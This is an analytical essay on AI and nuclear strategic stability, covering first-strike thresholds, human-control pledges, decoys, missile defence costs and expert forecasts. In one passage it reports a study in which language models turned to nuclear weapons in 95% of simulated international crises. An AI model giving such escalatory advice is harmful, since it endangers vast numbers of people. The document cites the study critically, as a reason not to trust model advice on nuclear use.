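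Payne (2025), who supports missile defence, grants in *The Twelve-Day War* that a 90% success rate could still mean "intolerable destruction" in an attack with thousands of Russian and Chinese warheads, but argues that this is only one possible attack and perhaps the easiest to deter. Against a single missile, a 90% chance of interception would be very valuable. Against five, the chance of stopping them all would fall to 59%, even if the attacker's decoys did not work.

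## Crisis stability: when vulnerability gives a reason to strike first

A government that does not want a nuclear war may still start one if it believes that an attack is coming and that the side that strikes first will suffer much less. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Better tracking, accuracy and missile defence can weaken it by increasing the advantage of striking first.

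### The burglar and the warning system

The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in a 1958 paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

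Schelling analysed this situation mathematically and found that a small fear on each side can spiral until somebody fires if people shoot from nervousness. The spiral does not occur between two people who act on calculation and both know the basic risks. If the original danger is large enough to make one of them shoot, the other will expect this and shoot too, but if it is too small, worrying about the other person's worries adds no reason to shoot.

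It can also appear between calm governments with imperfect warning systems. A government that fears an attack can set its system to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but causes more false alarms. Suppose the normal setting gives each side one false alarm per 1,000 days and the crisis setting gives one per 100. Over a ten-day crisis, the chance that at least one side has a false alarm rises from 2% to 18%. Each government chooses the sensitive setting partly because the other has become more dangerous, though both would be safer if neither had changed its setting.

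### A threshold for striking first

The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how likely an attack would have to seem before striking first became the better choice. In a simple version, D1 is the damage a state suffers if it strikes first, and D2 is the damage it suffers if the enemy does. Striking costs D1. Waiting costs D2 if an attack comes and nothing if it does not, so its average cost is D2 multiplied by the chance of an attack. A leader who thinks only of damage therefore strikes when:

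chance of being attacked > D1 ÷ D2

If a state expects damage of 80 when it strikes first (D1) and 100 when it is struck first (D2), striking first reduces its expected damage only if the probability of an enemy attack is above 80%. If counterforce and missile defence cut D1 to 20, this threshold falls to 20%. If D1 equals D2 because the enemy's forces would survive any attack, striking first gains nothing even when an enemy attack is certain.

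One side's improvement can give both sides a reason to strike first. Suppose that in a severe crisis each of two states sees a 25% chance that the other will attack through recklessness or error. If each prefers to strike first only when it puts the chance of an attack above 80%, both wait. If an improvement lowers one state's threshold to 20%, that state prefers to strike. The other state can work this out and now expects an attack, so it prefers to strike first too, even though its own weapons are no better.

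A new weapon can also lower a rival's threshold by raising the rival's D2. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, but they would be very useful in an American first strike. If they raised the Soviet Union's D2 from 100 to 160 and left its D1 at 80, its threshold would fall from 80% to 50%. Submarines and mobile missiles had the opposite effect, because the United States could use them to retaliate after an attack, but they didn't make an American first strike much stronger.

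### Politics, uncertainty and time

A leader who kills millions of people in a surprise attack may also lose allies, face revolt at home and be unable to live with the decision. If these consequences are as bad as another 30 units of damage, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%.

Ellsberg pointed out that the outcome of waiting can also get worse when no nuclear attack comes, for example if a state is losing a conventional war. If it would lose ten units from that defeat, a state with a D1 of 20 strikes once the chance of being attacked reaches 11%, instead of 20%. If it would lose more than 20, striking looks better even with no risk of being attacked.

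| Situation | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forces survive any attack | 100 ÷ 100 | 100% |
| Striking first helps a little | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Counterforce and defence cut D1 to 20 | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| The same, with a political cost of 30 | (20 + 30) ÷ 100 | 50% |
| D1 of 20, while losing a conventional war that costs 10 | (20 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) | 11% |

Nobody knows D1 in advance, because nobody has tried a disarming strike. An estimate of 20 could be the average of an 80% chance of suffering five units of damage and a 20% chance of suffering 80. A leader who would accept 20 units for certain might well refuse a one-in-five chance of national ruin. The shared errors that Bunn and Tsipis described, such as a wrong map or a faulty warhead design, produce this kind of uncertainty.

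The calculation also includes only two choices, whereas a real leader can call the other side, send submarines to sea or give up something in dispute. If a day of talks would cut the chance of an attack from 30% to 10%, a leader with a threshold of 20% should talk, provided that the attack is unlikely to come that day. Ellsberg claimed only that the framework could help people ask better questions than their own cruder models did, not that it could produce answers.

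War games give some evidence of how people behave when they have an advantage. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes experiments in which military officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. Some groups could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Most groups held back, and players have much less to lose than real leaders, but an advantage that leads even one group in ten to attack is dangerous.

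### What a frightened state does

D1, D2 and the chance of an attack are all a leader's estimates, so software can affect a crisis even if it doesn't work. A World Economic Forum article (2018), quoting Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, argues that a system that seems able to see everything could convince a rival that it is vulnerable to a disarming strike. The rival would then look for any way to restore the balance.

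It could adopt launch on warning. In the hypothetical attack at the start, 140 of 400 warheads survived, and firing half the silo missiles on warning raised the total to 235. Launch on warning raises the attacker's D1 and so makes a deliberate attack less attractive, but a false alarm could then start a war.

The state could also send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons early, which in the same example saves 36 of the 80 from a surprise attack. However, preparations to survive an attack look much like preparations to launch one, as the Soviet air alert did in 1983.

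Giving commanders authority to fire if the leadership dies protects against an attack on the capital. It also increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake or without permission. Building more weapons is less dangerous in the short term, but it takes years and gives the rival a reason to build more too.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. On this view, North Korea or Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States, so the states with the weakest forces would also have the most dangerous procedures.

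### The case for better warning and stronger forces

Better information can also prevent a war. Satellite photographs ended the American fear of a missile gap in 1961, and a warning system with fewer false alarms gives leaders fewer reasons to panic. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think, and doubts that AI will make mobile launchers or submarines easy to destroy. A rival that expects these forces to survive need not fear better tracking software very much.

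Better warning usually makes a crisis more stable, but Schelling found exceptions. Each government adjusts its warning system's settings in response to the other's, so a system that could give fewer false alarms can sometimes leave both sides with more of them. An improvement is safest when leaders use it to wait longer for confirmation rather than to launch sooner.

A second argument is that the ability to strike first prevents crises. Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist of the period, thought that the Soviet Union would avoid serious provocations if the United States had a good first-strike option. Ellsberg agreed that this effect was possible but rejected the policy. Suppose such an option halves the yearly chance of a severe crisis from 10% to 5%, but triples the chance that a crisis becomes a nuclear war from 2% to 6%. The yearly risk of war then rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. If the option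 halves the chance of a crisis, it reduces the risk of war only if it less than doubles the chance that a crisis becomes one. Nobody has good figures for either effect.

Some American officials still favour more nuclear options. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a conventional war, according to Perry World House. Limited options differ from a disarming strike, but a rival may struggle to tell which of the two an accurate weapon is for.

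The simplest argument for counterforce and missile defence is that they would save lives if deterrence failed. A defence that halved both D1 and D2 would save lives without changing the threshold. But a defence with few interceptors helps much more against weak retaliation than against a full attack. If it can stop 50 warheads, it stops one in eight of the enemy's full 400, but more than one in three of the 140 that survive a first strike. If damage were proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, the defence would lower the threshold from 35% (140 ÷ 400) to 26% (90 ÷ 350). The real threshold would be higher, since the first few dozen warheads could destroy the largest cities, but the defence would still lower it.

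### China, Russia and France

Recent decisions offer some evidence that fear of a disarming strike drives states to build weapons and prepare to fire quickly, though governments' stated reasons often differ from analysts' explanations.

China fits the prediction best. It has built about 320 new silos and is moving towards launch on warning. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a forecast that its arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the minimum level needed for national security and will never use nuclear weapons first.

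Many analysts infer that China wants to be sure it could retaliate despite accurate American missiles and missile defences, and more silos would help it do so. China might also want the status of a larger arsenal, or more freedom to act against Taiwan. Perry World House describes China's motives as uncertain and says that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, only the country's third there, highlighted that uncertainty. AI probably had little to do with the original decision to build more silos, because construction near Yumen began before the recent advances in AI and before Golden Dome.

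Russia has given a clearer reason for its new weapons, several of which President Putin presented in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Those weapons included a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Avangard glider and Poseidon, a large underwater drone. Schwartz and Horowitz also say they were designed to get around missile defences.

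These weapons are excessive as a response to the 44 American interceptors, which Russia's ordinary missiles could already overwhelm. They make more sense as insurance against a much larger defence in the future. If so, a government may react to a larger defence decades before anyone builds it, as rivals may now be doing with Golden Dome. Russia may also value the weapons for prestige and intimidation, and its public explanation does not rule that out.

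President Macron's order of 2 March 2026 to increase the number of French warheads fits less well. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts the French stockpile at around 290 warheads. Macron's stated reason for the increase was to preserve the "assured destructive power" of the French deterrent (Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). He also spoke of "multiple threats" (AFP, *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe*, 2026).

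CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) calls this the first increase in France's arsenal since 1992 and connects the policy with the war in Ukraine and changing American priorities. Macron's phrase could reflect a worry that Russian defences will improve, which would match the theory. But if allies doubt American protection, France has a reason to enlarge its arsenal even when nobody can find its submarines.

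The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their short war in 2025. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. One case cannot establish that such attacks are safe, but it shows that leaders under pressure can choose to wait.

### Gains that nobody can count

A rival can use satellite images to count silos, submarines in port and interceptor sites, but it has to guess how good a classifier is, because a better one running on existing computers doesn't show up in those images.

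A cautious government will plan for the worst. Suppose it has 80 mobile launchers and wants 40 to survive an attack. If the enemy can destroy half of them, 80 are enough. If better software lets the enemy destroy 90%, the government needs 400. Suppose it builds 400, but the software turns out to be poor and the enemy can still destroy only half. Then 200 launchers would survive, five times as many as the government wanted, and the enemy may feel it has to match the much larger force.

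Underrating the software is also dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes its launchers are hidden will not move them, protect them or build more. In a crisis, its rival may have a real chance of a disarming strike and might be tempted to use it before the government learns that its launchers can be found. The rival can also misjudge its own software. If it believes that D1 is 20 when the true value is 80, it may strike at a 30% chance of being attacked, when even a leader who considered only damage should have waited.

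Both errors are likely at different times. According to Horowitz, people often expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. During the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked. A rival without access to the test results would probably take even longer to reach an accurate view.

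Secrecy also weakens the case for counterforce as a deterrent. A state cannot deter a rival with an ability the rival doesn't know about, but revealing it gives the rival a chance to defeat it. The US Navy chose secrecy when it followed Soviet submarines in 1978.

This problem is also hard to solve through arms control. Schelling noted that two governments could agree to make their warning systems less sensitive, but neither could check the instructions the other had given its officers. He proposed measures that both sides could observe, such as giving up forces suited to surprise attack, or even having the richer side pay to improve the other's warning system. For AI, this would mean limiting the number of interceptors, tracking satellites or submarine-hunting vessels rather than the software.

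### Pledges to keep humans in control

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. That goes further than the statement did, because a president who reads an AI system's advice before making the final decision is still in control in the ordinary sense.

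The article proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having each one make its own declaration. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from the two governments, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That may matter more in a crisis, since each side could more easily ask about an alarm before acting on it.

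After another meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding that covers more than nuclear weapons. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Perry World House wrote that month that governments had still made no formal commitments to renounce AI launch decisions.

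Such pledges help prevent a computer from firing nuclear weapons on a false alarm, but they don't stop AI from changing D1 and D2. A state could keep its promise while using AI to find launchers, follow submarines, choose targets and guide interceptors. If this cut its D1 from 80 to 20, a human would still make the decision, but would have a reason to strike at a 20% risk of attack instead of 80%.

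Human control also protects less if people trust the machine too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag and followed its incorrect recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

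Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, therefore calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants a formal, ideally binding, commitment and technical barriers that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He also asks states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This last proposal would do the most for crisis stability, but a state will accept it only if it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack, which depends on how well an adversary can track and target them.

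### Automation and the credibility of threats

A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war over a limited goal is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared this to a person in a rowing boat who threatens to tip it over and drown everyone unless the other person rows. Nobody would believe that threat, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over could work, because the person only has to accept some risk of drowning.

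An automatic launch system could have a similar effect by removing a leader's chance to back down. The Soviet Perimeter system was a partial precedent, though it was meant for retaliation and passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Supporters of an American version make the same defensive argument that an enemy gains nothing by killing the leadership if retaliation will follow anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about an offensive use, in which a state invades a neighbour and threatens automatic nuclear attack on anyone who intervenes.

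*Out of the Loop* tested how British members of parliament and two samples of the British public responded to Russian nuclear threats. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, then a Russian warning to NATO that varied between groups. Some warnings were vague, some explicitly threatened nuclear attack, and some added that an automated system would carry it out. Participants found explicit threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them.

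The additional effect of automation was weaker. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made threats more credible or effective, but the researchers called this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Their 2026 article omits this caveat and says that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but the more cautious wording is more reliable. Automated threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of disarmament than vague warnings did. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not.

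The participants also did not have to wonder whether the automated system was real. A government making such a threat would have to prove that the system was switched on and that nobody could switch it off. Foreign inspectors could not easily confirm this, for the same reason that they cannot measure a secret classifier, so the target might reasonably suspect a bluff. Convincing proof would require actually running such a system, which would endanger both sides. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each day, a 60-day standoff would carry about a 6% risk of accidental nuclear war.

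Schwartz and Horowitz recommend preparing for a rival that might build such systems, not building them. Such a system would contradict the 2024 statement on human control by the United States and China, but Russia, which posed the threat in the experiment, was not part of that statement.

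## What experts expect AI to change

The advantage of striking first depends on how well a state can find, hit and intercept the other side's weapons, and AI may improve all three. Experts disagree about whether the improvement could ever be enough for a disarming strike. They mostly agree on the physics, but differ over how quickly a threatened state would respond and whether AI helps the side hiding its weapons as much as the side searching for them.

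### The RAND workshops

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the participants. The first workshop had 16, many of them RAND researchers. The second had 19, including prominent AI researchers and nuclear-weapon experts from the American national laboratories. The third had 15, among them officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department.

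The organisers assumed that future politics would be easier to predict than future AI, so they began with four political scenarios. In one, New START collapses and Russia gains a significant lead in long-range nuclear weapons by the early 2030s. In another, China gradually builds as many weapons as the United States and Russia. In the third, Pakistan persuades an invading Indian army to withdraw by launching a nuclear attack. In the fourth, North Korea's regime is collapsing and attacks its neighbours. Participants worked out what forces each country would have and what AI could do for them.

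The experts agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability, but not on how. At the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track an enemy's missile launchers. Another group disagreed. It included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to produce fakes that another mistakes for real data. This group thought most machine-learning programs are inherently easy to fool, so a state could hide its launchers by feeding misleading signals to the enemy's software.

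Participants also disagreed about whether leaders would let a computer advise them on nuclear war. Younger people seemed more comfortable with the idea.

Geist and Lohn sorted these opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the data would be too poor, and the problem too complicated, for AI to make much difference. "Alarmists" expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable, or at least to make a rival believe they were. "Subversionists" focused on how an enemy could deceive the software, which might protect a hidden launcher but also conceal an attack.

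These are the opinions of at most 50 people, and Geist and Lohn attach no probabilities to them. They also warn that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented the Complacents.

A RAND model of attacks on moving launchers provides firmer evidence. Even an attacker that knew a launcher's position at the moment of firing would need three W88 warheads to cover everywhere the launcher could go during their ten-minute flight. At that rate, attacking China's 132 intercontinental launchers would take 396 warheads, nearly all the W88s the United States has. With cruise missiles fired from nearby, one or two warheads per launcher would be enough. Geist and Lohn therefore expected a serious threat only from forces based near the launchers, however good the tracking software was.

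### What has happened since 2017

New START has ended, but Russia has no significant lead over the United States in deployed strategic warheads. China's arsenal has grown quickly but is still far smaller than either country's. No country has used a nuclear weapon since the scenarios were written. The organisers meant the scenarios as starting points for discussion, so these results are weak evidence of how good the participants' judgement was.

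Their expectations about AI are a better test. A few participants thought progress might level off, but it has not. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 a program might outplay people at parts of a military war game. They mentioned StarCraft, a computer game in which players build and command armies, as a step towards this. AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached the game's top rank in 2019.

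Experts also expected military staff to rely on AI for advice, sometimes more than was justified. By 2026 American commanders were using it to draw up lists of targets in Iran, and Bloomberg's account of the Minab school strike describes this kind of excessive trust.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. The models had nothing to lose in a simulation, so their advice might differ in a real war. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that is good at games would give sound advice on nuclear weapons.

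The war with Iran supports RAND's point about distance, since the attackers succeeded mainly where they could keep armed drones overhead. Some of the AI researchers at the second workshop suggested that governments might be able to control AI through the few factories that make its processors. Many other participants doubted this, but it was a good prediction. The United States has since restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Pimpale expects these controls to become much less effective by about 2030, when both countries will probably be able to make their own.

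### Lieber and Press: arms cuts are becoming dangerous

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center brief that nuclear forces are already becoming less survivable. Greater accuracy has made hardening less effective, better sensors are doing the same to concealment, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced redundancy. They conclude that further cuts could make a disarming strike easier, because treaties reduce the number of targets while the non-nuclear forces that threaten those targets keep growing.

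Suppose two rivals each have 200 silos and can spare 400 nuclear warheads to attack the other's silos, or two warheads per silo. If a treaty halves both numbers, each side still has two warheads per silo. But if one side also has 200 conventional missiles that can destroy a silo, and the treaty does not cover them, that side goes from three weapons per enemy silo to four.

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep survivable nuclear forces, while weaker ones will struggle to do so. They also think the United States will improve its sensors and precision weapons for conventional wars whatever it decides about nuclear strategy. So they conclude that an arms race "seems nearly inevitable" and that American restraint would achieve little.

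Their models support the claim about silos much better than the claim about hidden weapons. Sensors have improved, but this doesn't show that anyone can find all of a major power's submarines and launchers at once. The effect of a cut also depends on which weapons a state gives up. In the hypothetical attack at the start, 140 of 400 warheads survived, and only ten of those were in silos. The number of survivors would have been 135 if the state had scrapped half its 200 silo warheads beforehand and the attacker had still destroyed 95% of the other half.

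A treaty could also limit the non-nuclear weapons that threaten mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable ban on basing such weapons within a certain distance of the launchers. Even if some competition is inevitable, restraint could still affect its scale and pace.

### Winter-Levy and Lalwani: the attacker needs near-perfection

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think AI will probably not end mutual vulnerability. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* and in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in November 2025 and published in March 2026. An attacker has to defeat silos, launchers and submarines at the same time, while the defender needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. If the attacker has a 95% chance of complete success against each type of force, and the chances are independent, its chance of defeating all three is 86%. To reach 95% overall, it would need more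 than 98% against each.

Attacking the command network instead would also be difficult. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI might find ways to break into the software, but an attacker could not safely test its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to use a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

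Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would still have to decide whether to believe this, and then whether to risk the country by acting on it.

This argument depends on what leaders count as success. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over whether destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve much. Most academics think it would achieve little, because the rest could devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", whose view has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. AI that fell well short of perfection could matter a great deal to a leader who agreed with them.

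The argument also assumes that defenders adapt in time, but Winter-Levy accepts that they may not. The Soviet Union was slow to respond to American submarine tracking, which gave the US Navy an advantage for years. He thinks a very rapid advance in AI could create similar periods of vulnerability.

### Geist: AI also helps the hider

Edward Geist, one of the organisers of RAND's research on the subject, has since developed the Subversionists' argument. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) suggested that deception "could prove to be AI's killer app". Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) combines strategic argument with mathematical models of tracking and deception, and ends by arguing for "tempered" optimism. Karadeniz's review of the book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes its idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would mislead an enemy by combining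 faked media, false signals and radar deception.

More computing power might not defeat such a system. If 80 launchers are hidden among 400 dummies, any one vehicle has a 17% chance of being real. By Bayes' rule, if real and dummy vehicles look identical to every sensor, that chance stays at 17% however many pictures the attacker takes and however good its software is.

A small flaw in the dummies makes real launchers easier to identify. If a real launcher is three times as likely as a dummy to produce a certain heat pattern, seeing that pattern once raises the probability that a target is real from 17% to 38%. Five independent clues of the same strength raise it to 98%, so deception works only if the hider removes nearly all the flaws, including ones that show up only on sensors it may not know about. AI could help the hider search for those flaws before the enemy finds them.

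A state can also mislead the software while it is learning. For example, it could send the same type of fuel lorry out with its launchers for years, so that the enemy's classifier learned to identify the launchers by the lorry. It would then leave the lorries behind in a crisis. Geist and Lohn include such false precedents, along with hacking and planted examples, among the ways to corrupt training data.

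Some physical properties, such as mass, are hard to fake. Pimpale describes a Cold War idea for missile defence in which a laser pulse would give each object in space a slight push. A light decoy would change course, while a heavy warhead would hardly move. An attacker could defeat this test by making decoys as heavy as warheads, but a missile could then carry far fewer of them.

Deception can also make a crisis more dangerous. Geist and Lohn point out that a state might try a surprise attack because it believed it could fool the victim's warning software. Even if deception generally favours the hider, hiding launchers adds to stability while hiding an attack reduces it.

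### Pimpale: a large lead could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale reaches a different conclusion by asking what a disarming strike would cost to prepare. The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, when AI does nearly all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China has a large lead in the technology. The attack comes in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port, and interceptors shoot down any surviving missiles launched in retaliation.

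The result depends heavily on the price of those interceptors. Pimpale estimates that putting 100,000 of them in orbit would cost about $20 billion, half of it for launches. That leaves $100,000 to build each interceptor, whereas the Congressional Budget Office assumed $22 million for each satellite in its design, 220 times as much. Most of the gap comes from Pimpale's starting point, a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles equivalent to roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor today. Pimpale then assumes large savings from AI and mass production. Nobody ever built Brilliant Pebbles in quantity, so the 1988 price remains untested.

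| Price of each interceptor | Cost of 100,000, before launch | Yearly cost if they last five years |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (Pimpale) | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| $2.2 million (a tenth of the budget office's figure) | $220 billion | $44 billion |
| $22 million (the budget office's figure) | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |

At the higher starting price, the system would take about half the American defence budget every year. A tenfold saving would cut that to about 5%, shown in the middle row, and make the system affordable. At the budget office's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, 100,000 satellites could engage about 128 missiles launched together, more than the few dozen Pimpale expects to survive.

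Pimpale calls the analysis qualitative and names its main uncertainties. AI might design a cheap interceptor but not help much with building hundreds of thousands of them, because factories depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The attack would also require a huge number of people to coordinate without a leak.

### Goldstein and Salib: simple weapons may resist advanced AI

Other forecasts begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race to build AGI. They say deterrence would keep the winner from ruling the world, and that everyone would be in greater danger if it failed, whoever won.

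Goldstein and Salib think nuclear weapons might resist AGI partly because the technology is old. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with equipment that a 1950s engineer would recognise. This is a good reason to think the weapons themselves would be hard to hack, but old technology doesn't make missiles harder to find or protect the systems that pass on launch orders. Goldstein and Salib recognise those systems as a possible weakness.

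A frightened government could respond by letting more people order a launch, or by building a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. It could even threaten to damage the world's climate by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib consider these measures extraordinarily dangerous.

They also expect AGI to matter below the nuclear level. A country with much better conventional forces could win wars in third countries, where its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange. The article relies on reasoning alone, and they call for military and AI experts to work together on better analysis.

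### Scharre and Depp: nuclear uses come second for now

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that putting AI into the nuclear chain of command would bring opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting command networks from hackers, but the Pentagon was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work.

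They call China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control a valuable first step. Their review covers what governments are doing now, so it isn't evidence for or against a forecast for the 2030s. However, the conventional uses of AI the Pentagon favours include finding and tracking targets, which could threaten a rival's nuclear forces even with no AI in the nuclear chain of command.

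### Russian and Chinese assessments

Russian President Vladimir Putin has described the stakes in much stronger terms than Goldstein and Salib. In September 2017 he said that the country leading in AI would rule the world, and that the technology brought "colossal opportunities" and "threats that are difficult to predict" (Lohn and Geist, 2018, *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*). His statement was political and was not based on any analysis of submarines or launchers.

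Geist and Lohn found more specific fears in Russia's military press, where analysts had argued for years about whether American technology could destroy their country's nuclear forces. They think such fears led Russia to put less trust in mobile launchers and return to large silo missiles, such as the Sarmat, which Russia would probably have to launch during an attack to keep them from being destroyed. This is an American interpretation of Russian motives, but if it is right, Russia adopted a more dangerous posture in response to a tracking ability that the United States had not demonstrated.

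Chinese technical studies differ widely on how easily submarines can be detected. The helicopter researchers claimed that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%, while another Chinese team's simulations found that radar would often miss a slow, deep submarine. Both teams assessed particular sensors and did not examine whether China's own deterrent would survive.

### How much an attacker could test

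An attacker could test parts of a disarming strike, though Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that nobody can rehearse one in full. A navy that thinks it is tracking a rival's submarines can predict when each one will return to port, then check by satellite. As with the decoy tests in missile defence, 59 correct predictions in a row would make the navy 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 20.

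With five submarines at sea, however, a failure rate of one in 20 would leave only a 77% chance of having tracked them all. If the rival made 12 patrols a year, the 59 returns needed for the test would also take almost five years, and faster AI research would not shorten that time. The results might not hold in a crisis, when more submarines would leave port and their crews would be more careful.

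Pimpale's two to five years therefore leave little time for this kind of testing. An attacker could accept less evidence, but it would then rely on its interceptors to make up for more mistakes, and those interceptors would have faced only test targets.

### What a rival would notice

A state can hide improvements to its software, but Winter-Levy and Pimpale agree that a rival would notice a large missile defence. Pimpale expects such a defence to take three to five years to build.

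This is a problem for a surprise attack, because the attacker would need the interceptors to stop any missiles that its first strike missed. Building thousands of them would give its rival years to respond, but a state that relied only on secret software would have to find almost all of its rival's weapons. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as, for example, a network of data centres, but admits that spies could expose the plan.

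The attacker could also build openly and hope its rival would give in without a war. But the rival would then know what it faced and could start working on countermeasures at once.

### The defender's cheap replies

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put much of their confidence in simple countermeasures such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster vehicles. If a country added 400 dummies to 80 real launchers, an attacker that could not tell them apart would face 480 targets. At RAND's rate of three W88 warheads per target, the attacker would need 1,440 W88s, more than three times as many as the United States has.

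Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could find a way around each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. This is most convincing for complicated equipment and less so for dummies, since the attacker may need a new sensor to identify a dummy that the defender built in a week. Cheap satellites also help the attacker less than they seem to, because they cannot distinguish two objects that look the same to their sensors.

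States could respond by driving launchers faster and letting more officers order a launch, but Winter-Levy warns that both make accidents more likely. These measures could preserve deterrence but make accidental war more likely.

A lagging state might also attack its rival's AI programme. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage would discourage either side from seeking a decisive lead. Pimpale thinks sabotage would have to come early, because destroying the computers that train new models does little once dangerous models exist.

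Timing is a problem in negotiation too. A leading state that expects its advantage to grow will want more from a treaty than the present balance of power justifies. The lagging state may find those terms insulting, but Pimpale expects it to get worse terms if it waits.

### Whether faster AI research means faster weapons

The AI part of Pimpale's timetable already looks too slow. In early 2026, Pimpale judged that the best models could complete one-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and expected them to handle tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. By December 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

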